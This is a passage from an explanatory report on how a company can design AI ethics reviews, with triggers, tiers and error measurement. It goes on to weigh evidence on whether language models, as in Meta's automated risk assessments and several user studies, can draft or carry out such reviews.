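3. Does it tell people what they are owed or entitled to, without a member of staff checking?
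4. Does it monitor individual employees or customers?

The ranking tool needs a review under the first question because it sets the order in which recruiters read CVs. The chatbot needs one under the third question. The marketing model breaks the second ban. A forecast of how many sofas each warehouse needs, or a program that finds a free hour for an interview, can go ahead because the answer to all four questions is no. The bans alone would not have caught the problem with the CV tool, since HR never meant to mark women down and would discover that the tool did so only by testing it.

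A policy can have better triggers if it starts from specific bad outcomes instead of values, as Blackman now recommends in *Unscripted with Reid Blackman* (Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz, 2026). A team thinking about "fairness" may never get to the third question, but it would if someone imagined a customer giving up a refund because the chatbot was wrong.

Small changes in a policy's wording can greatly affect which uses it treats as risky, as the US government's inventory of its own AI shows. In 2024, agencies had to apply extra safeguards to uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. In 2025, the test became whether the AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the share of uses in the riskier category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Of the uses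 that Brookings could match between the two years, 32 left that category, including software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of these changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Part of the fall comes from a change in what the space agency NASA reports. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research, and only one of them is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Still, the new wording leaves a gap, because HR could truthfully say that the ranking tool is not the principal basis for hiring anyone, even though it determines whose CVs recruiters read. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell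 whether AI is "part of the decision-making process". That test would flag more harmless uses, so a company that adopts it should screen the flagged uses before any full review.

A policy that reviews only large projects can also miss serious risks, although size is easy to measure. In the UK regulator's data on technology changes, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, 3.8% of "major" changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. These figures imply that major changes made up about 8% of the total and caused about 19% of the incidents, so a firm that reviewed only major changes would have missed the causes of about four in five incidents. This is an analogy from software, but a retailer that reviewed only AI contracts above, say, $50,000 would similarly miss the match score in its recruitment software, which came free with an update.

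Before adopting its trigger questions, the company can ask two people in different departments to answer them separately for 20 short descriptions of uses. If their answers to a question differ, its wording needs to be clearer.

### Tiers, shortcuts and how people game them

With bans and triggers in place, the retailer can sort its uses into tiers:

| Tier | Example | What happens | Time limit |
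|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Credit offers aimed at people short of money | The use stops | None |
| Full review | Ranking job applicants | The ethics office reviews it and escalates if necessary | 20 working days |
| Short check | Choosing which customers see a sofa advert | The department's champion spends an hour on it | 3 working days |
| List only | Forecasting warehouse stock | The owner enters it in the inventory | None |

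The London School of Economics calls on its full research ethics board only for the most complicated projects, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Ethics of Managing People's Data*. Some companies use a single intake form to sort all their risk assessments, according to Altiorem.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that tiers help people notice serious risks. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug warnings where the software ranked warnings by severity, and 34% where it did not. The comparison covered only two hospitals, and the 100% rate may mean that the software did not let clinicians reject those warnings. According to a 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*,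 support for tiered warnings comes from single-site studies.

Owners can play down a use to get it into a lower tier, for example by calling a ranking "advisory". Factual questions make this harder, and the ethics office can check a sample of the answers. The company also has to enforce whatever a tier requires. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

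Pre-approved patterns save time on recurring uses. The ethics office might give a single approval to all chatbots that answer only from published shop policies, link to their source and pass disputes to staff. Later chatbots that fit the pattern would then need only an inventory entry. Altiorem reports that some organisations already use one assessment for comparable uses, but that the criteria for "comparable" are unclear, so people could apply a pattern too broadly. HR could claim that its sick-pay chatbot fits the shop-policy pattern, although the people at risk would be unwell employees. The US government's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) lets agencies certify common commercial AI products together instead of reporting each use, but they must still report any high-impact use individually. The retailer could likewise decide that a yes to any trigger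 question cancels the pre-approval, unless the pattern's conditions already cover that risk.

Time limits protect teams from endless reviews. If the time runs out, the case should go to a named executive who has to decide within a few days. Automatic approval would let a team avoid review by submitting just before the holidays, and automatic refusal would let a reviewer block a project by ignoring it. A team can also use up the time by sending an incomplete file, and a reviewer can gain time by asking one more question. To prevent this, the time limit can start when the file meets a published list of requirements and be paused only once. The company also has to set limits that its reviewers can meet. For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS (2024) asked each ethics reviewer to take at most five papers within a fixed period, and set aside a separate period for late requests.

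Exemptions are the easiest shortcut to abuse, because exempt uses often go untracked. NASA told FedScoop that its listed AI uses rose from 18 to 425 because of fuller reporting, with no major change in its actual use of AI, so hundreds of projects had previously been missing from the inventory. In 2025, agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed were high-impact but later decided were not. Some agencies removed the high-impact label around the deadline for meeting the minimum safeguards. They may have been correcting honest mistakes or avoiding work, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. A company can allow exemptions for pilots and emergencies if someone outside the team approves them, they stay in the inventory, and they expire. Without an expiry date, a three-month pilot could still be choosing real applicants two years later.

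A team can withdraw a use after a bad review and resubmit it under a new name. Nishi and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. The company can do the same by giving each use a permanent number and requiring its owner to list any earlier version that a reviewer questioned.

### How a company can measure its own errors

The example used invented numbers, but a real company has to estimate its errors. False negatives, the serious uses it missed, are harder to estimate than false positives because nobody has looked closely at the uses that the process cleared.

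The company can start by fully reviewing a random sample of the uses it cleared. Under the narrower rule, it cleared 922 uses, of which 10 were serious. If it reviewed 100 of the 922, it would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 10. Finding none would therefore be only mildly reassuring, and would be consistent with as many as 25 missed cases. Reviewing 100 uses would also take 2,000 hours, more than all of that year's regular reviews. The company could spread the sample over several years, or concentrate it on departments where a missed case would do the most harm, as long as it accounts for this when estimating the total number of missed cases.

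The company can test the full reviews by having a second reviewer judge one case in ten without seeing the first verdict. Disagreements show where the standards are unclear, but reviewers who agree may both have overlooked the same fault, as could easily have happened with Optum's algorithm. The company can therefore also give reviewers disguised past cases with a known fault. If they recognise the fault in 14 out of 20, the best estimate is that they recognise 70% of such faults, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

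False positives are easier to count, because the company can record what triggered each full review and whether it found a serious problem. If one trigger has led to 60 reviews and none found anything, the company should narrow it. But a review that changes nothing is not always a false alarm. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one warning in eleven justified new action, partly because doctors were already managing many of the other risks, and suggests that the warnings may have prompted them to do so. Likewise, a team that knows it will be asked about women's scores may fix the problem before the review.

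When something does go wrong, the company can trace the incident back to the point where the process failed:

| What happened | What to improve |
|---|---|
| The use was not in the inventory | The search for uses |
| It was listed, but no trigger applied | The triggers |
| A trigger applied, but the screener cleared it | The screener's training or time |
| A full review approved it | The review method or the choice of reviewers |
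| The reviewers set conditions that nobody carried out | The follow-up |

Tracing works only for harms that someone notices, so the retailer still needs its recruiters' random check to find good applicants whom the CV tool ranked too low.

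## Can AI carry out the reviews?

A language model can read a completed questionnaire and write several pages about the risks in under a minute, so it could shorten the queues that form when a few people review everything. Meta has automated much of its reviewing this way.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Before Meta changes one of its apps, it checks whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Human evaluators used to do almost all of this work. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents which showed that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, as Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. The documents describe the new procedure:

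1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, the team gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements.
3. The team verifies that it has met the requirements, then launches.

Previously, no update at Meta could reach users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new procedure, people review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. The product team decides whether to ask for this review. As well as automating decisions, Meta therefore let product teams judge whether their own case was unusual and whether their own safeguards were in place.

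Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true, since a small change in a sensitive area may carry little risk. Someone still has to recognise which changes are small, however. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details when Fortune asked.

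Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive expected that more launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought a company needs to use AI to be both fast and thorough, but that people must check it. Meta said it was auditing the automated decisions.

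The European Union may be partly exempt. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU, where the law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. If reviews in the EU do differ from those elsewhere, Meta could compare how many problems each system misses.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of compliance and privacy for Meta's products, told staff that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". He said technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025).

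*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes how Meta uses AI in the tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews it conducts each year. The AI fills in forms in advance, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals for problems during development. In most cases it makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

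This suggests more human checking than the 2025 documents did, but it doesn't show how much more. If Meta held 30,000 reviews a year and an expert spent 20 minutes on each, about six full-time employees could do all the checking. At 20 hours each, the checking would take 375 full-time employees. Protti also gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many serious risks the AI misses or how often experts overrule it.

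Meta does give such figures for content moderation, a separate programme in which AI helps remove posts that break its rules. The company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the results were a mess, especially in languages other than English. A system can improve on average and still get worse for some groups, so if Meta publishes error rates for risk review, it should break them down by type of risk and by the people affected.

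Meta also has a safeguard that does not depend on a questionnaire. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces privacy requirements when a program accesses data. The furniture retailer could use similar software to stop the marketing model from reading customers' repayment records, but not to decide whether its credit offers are fair.

### Five jobs for a language model

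A review consists of several jobs, and a language model can fail at each in a different way:

| Job | Example at the retailer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unlisted uses | Searching contracts, logs and suppliers' update notes for features that score people | A chatbot on an employee's own phone leaves no trace in these records |
| Drafting an assessment | Turning the vendor's documents into a first draft | The draft repeats the vendor's claims or fills gaps with guesses |
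| Suggesting harms | Listing the ways a CV ranking could wrong applicants | The list covers familiar harms and omits those peculiar to shop jobs |
| Matching rules | Comparing a use with the company's triggers and the law | The rule is out of date, or the description of the use is wrong |
| Finding similar cases | Linking a new debt-chasing agent to the committee's decision on credit offers | The search finds similar wording but not similar ethical problems |

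In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model sorted AI systems into the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, and did better on those that the Act describes explicitly. The rules also change, so someone has to keep the model supplied with the current text. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests AI assistants on the Act as it stood on May 1, 2026, less than three months before amendments brought in new deadlines and prohibitions. An assistant that scored full marks on this test could still give the retailer the wrong deadline for its CV tool.

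An AI that searches for similar cases can base a draft review on real events, but it cannot find events that nobody recorded. *HARNESS* (2025) describes software that writes hazard reports for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites from records of past events. GPT-4 graded 20 of the reports, giving them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 each for completeness and specificity, because some site-specific hazards were missing. The result is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and graded by another language model.

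A company can also use AI to look for new kinds of harm in what people write. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does this with comments on Reddit, and warns that Reddit's users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated. If the retailer searched its customer complaints the same way, it would miss people who gave up on a refund without complaining.

### More relevant risks, or only longer lists?

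*Farsight* (2024) is a tool that suggests possible harms while a developer writes prompts, the instructions for a language model. It compares the prompt with news reports about AI failures and displays a warning if many are similar. The developer can then open a diagram in which a language model generates possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms they could suffer.

In the study, 42 Google employees first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they assessed an article summariser without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The guide made almost no difference. People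 who used both the guide and a version of Farsight listed about four more harms with Farsight, counting only harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues. This was true of either version.

The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, so the longer lists seem to have contained more risks worth considering. However, the raters agreed so little that they could have missed a modest fall in quality. Better evidence comes from how the participants' thinking changed. At first, most looked for technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more considered who would use the system and who else it might affect. After seeing a suggestion that an HR department might screen job applicants with the toxicity detector, one participant realised that it might wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups.

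Longer lists do not always contain more of the risks that matter most. In the earlier experiment with AI-simulated stakeholders, all the additional risks were further down the chain of consequences. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, avoided this problem by having every participant choose exactly three privacy risks. Their 24 participants worked on AI products but were not privacy experts. Each assessed either an AI meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Half used a tool with AI suggestions and half a template with the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which tool had produced them:

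| Experts' average rating, out of 6 | With AI suggestions | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

This is good evidence that AI suggestions can help non-experts choose more relevant risks, because nobody could score better by writing a longer list. But the experts did not measure which important risks were missing. They also rated the AI-assisted descriptions as clearer, and clear writing may have made the risks seem more relevant.

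AI can also help engage staff who consider such reviews a nuisance. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers used GPT-4o to write surprising stories about harm from participants' own projects. In one example, a maintenance system delays repairs to a rarely used lift, and the one disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped. Most of the 29 participants had no strong interest in responsible AI. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer AI-written ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. In a separate test, 89% of the surprising stories were relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain ones, but that small loss is acceptable if the team would otherwise treat the review as a formality.

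### How much can AI find on its own?

In these studies, people chose which suggestions to keep. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI without that help. It gave five language models the system descriptions from 73 privacy impact assessments published by US federal agencies, without the agencies' analysis, and asked for up to ten risks for each system. An average of 44% of the risks listed by the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched one in the agency's document, and the model found 42% of the agency's risks. Copying the risks from another, randomly chosen agency document would have scored about 19% on both measures.

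The 44% may be too harsh, since a risk that the agency left out can still be real. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments, but they tested only small models. The much stronger models available to companies in December 2026 would probably score higher.

The pattern of errors is more useful than the overall score. Across all the models, the lists left out 30.5% of risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2% of risks about people being unable to see, correct or challenge what a system held about them. A company should test any model for this gap, however capable it is in general, because rejected job applicants face the second kind of risk.

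An AI reviewer can also give a verdict when it should ask for more information. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) describes 138 AI-generated uses of AI. Human annotators judged 93% of the risks generated for these uses correct, but the model classified 14 of the uses as low-risk when experts thought there was too little information to decide. In an automated process, those 14 would go ahead. A company can reduce this danger by adding "not enough information" as a possible verdict and sending all those cases to a person.

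Two studies of cybersecurity suggest that AI may also rate risks too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally gave lower ratings than human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers had a model play a panel of experts. The simulated experts differed less from one another than real ones did, and their estimates may have been too low. These findings may not apply to ethical risks, but a company should not treat ten answers from one model as ten independent opinions.

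### Wrong forms, shared blind spots and trusting reviewers

An AI reviewer that sees only a questionnaire depends on what the product team writes. If HR describes the CV ranking as advisory, even a perfect reviewer could classify it as low-risk. A stronger model could help if the company let it examine the system as well as the form, because it could then see from the software's logs that recruiters opened only 40 of the 300 CVs for a vacancy. This would be an advantage over a busy human reviewer, although the company would have to limit the model's access to applicants' data.

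A second problem is that one model may make the same mistake about every product. Suppose ten of the retailer's uses give people no way to correct an error, and a different person reviews each one. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of overlooking this, the chance that all ten do is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At least one will almost certainly notice, and the company can then recheck the other uses. A single model that misses this problem could approve all ten, and nobody would have a reason to look again. But once the company discovers the mistake, it can correct the model's instructions and recheck its whole inventory in a day, which human reviewers could not do. A second model from another developer may help, but Zheng and colleagues found the same weak area in models from several developers.

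The third problem is that human reviewers may accept whatever the AI has drafted. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study warned that less experienced people might think "sure, this looks good, and accept". People are at least wary of poor drafts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), 12 safety and security experts examined a risk assessment that an older Llama model had written for forestry machinery, and none considered it trustworthy. A stronger model will make fewer errors, but reviewers may also stop looking for them.

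Another participant in the Privy study wrote down their own ideas before reading the AI's, and suggested that the software require this of everyone. The retailer could hide each draft until the reviewer has named the three most important risks. It could also remove a known serious risk from 20 drafts and count how often reviewers put it back. If they put it back only six times, they are mostly approving the AI's work.

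Even a complete and accurate draft would not have settled the dispute over the marketing model, because the two sides disagreed about values, not facts. An AI reviewer could set out the arguments, but the committee and the chief executive would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

The retailer may also save more time by using AI to help its reviewers than by letting AI clear uses alone. In the earlier example of a two-stage process, a large company spent 425 hours on short checks and 1,980 hours on 99 full reviews. If AI did all the short checks, it would save at most 425 hours, and any serious use it wrongly cleared would go ahead unless a later sample caught it. AI drafts that cut each full review from 20 hours to 12 would save 792 hours, and a person would still examine all 99 uses.
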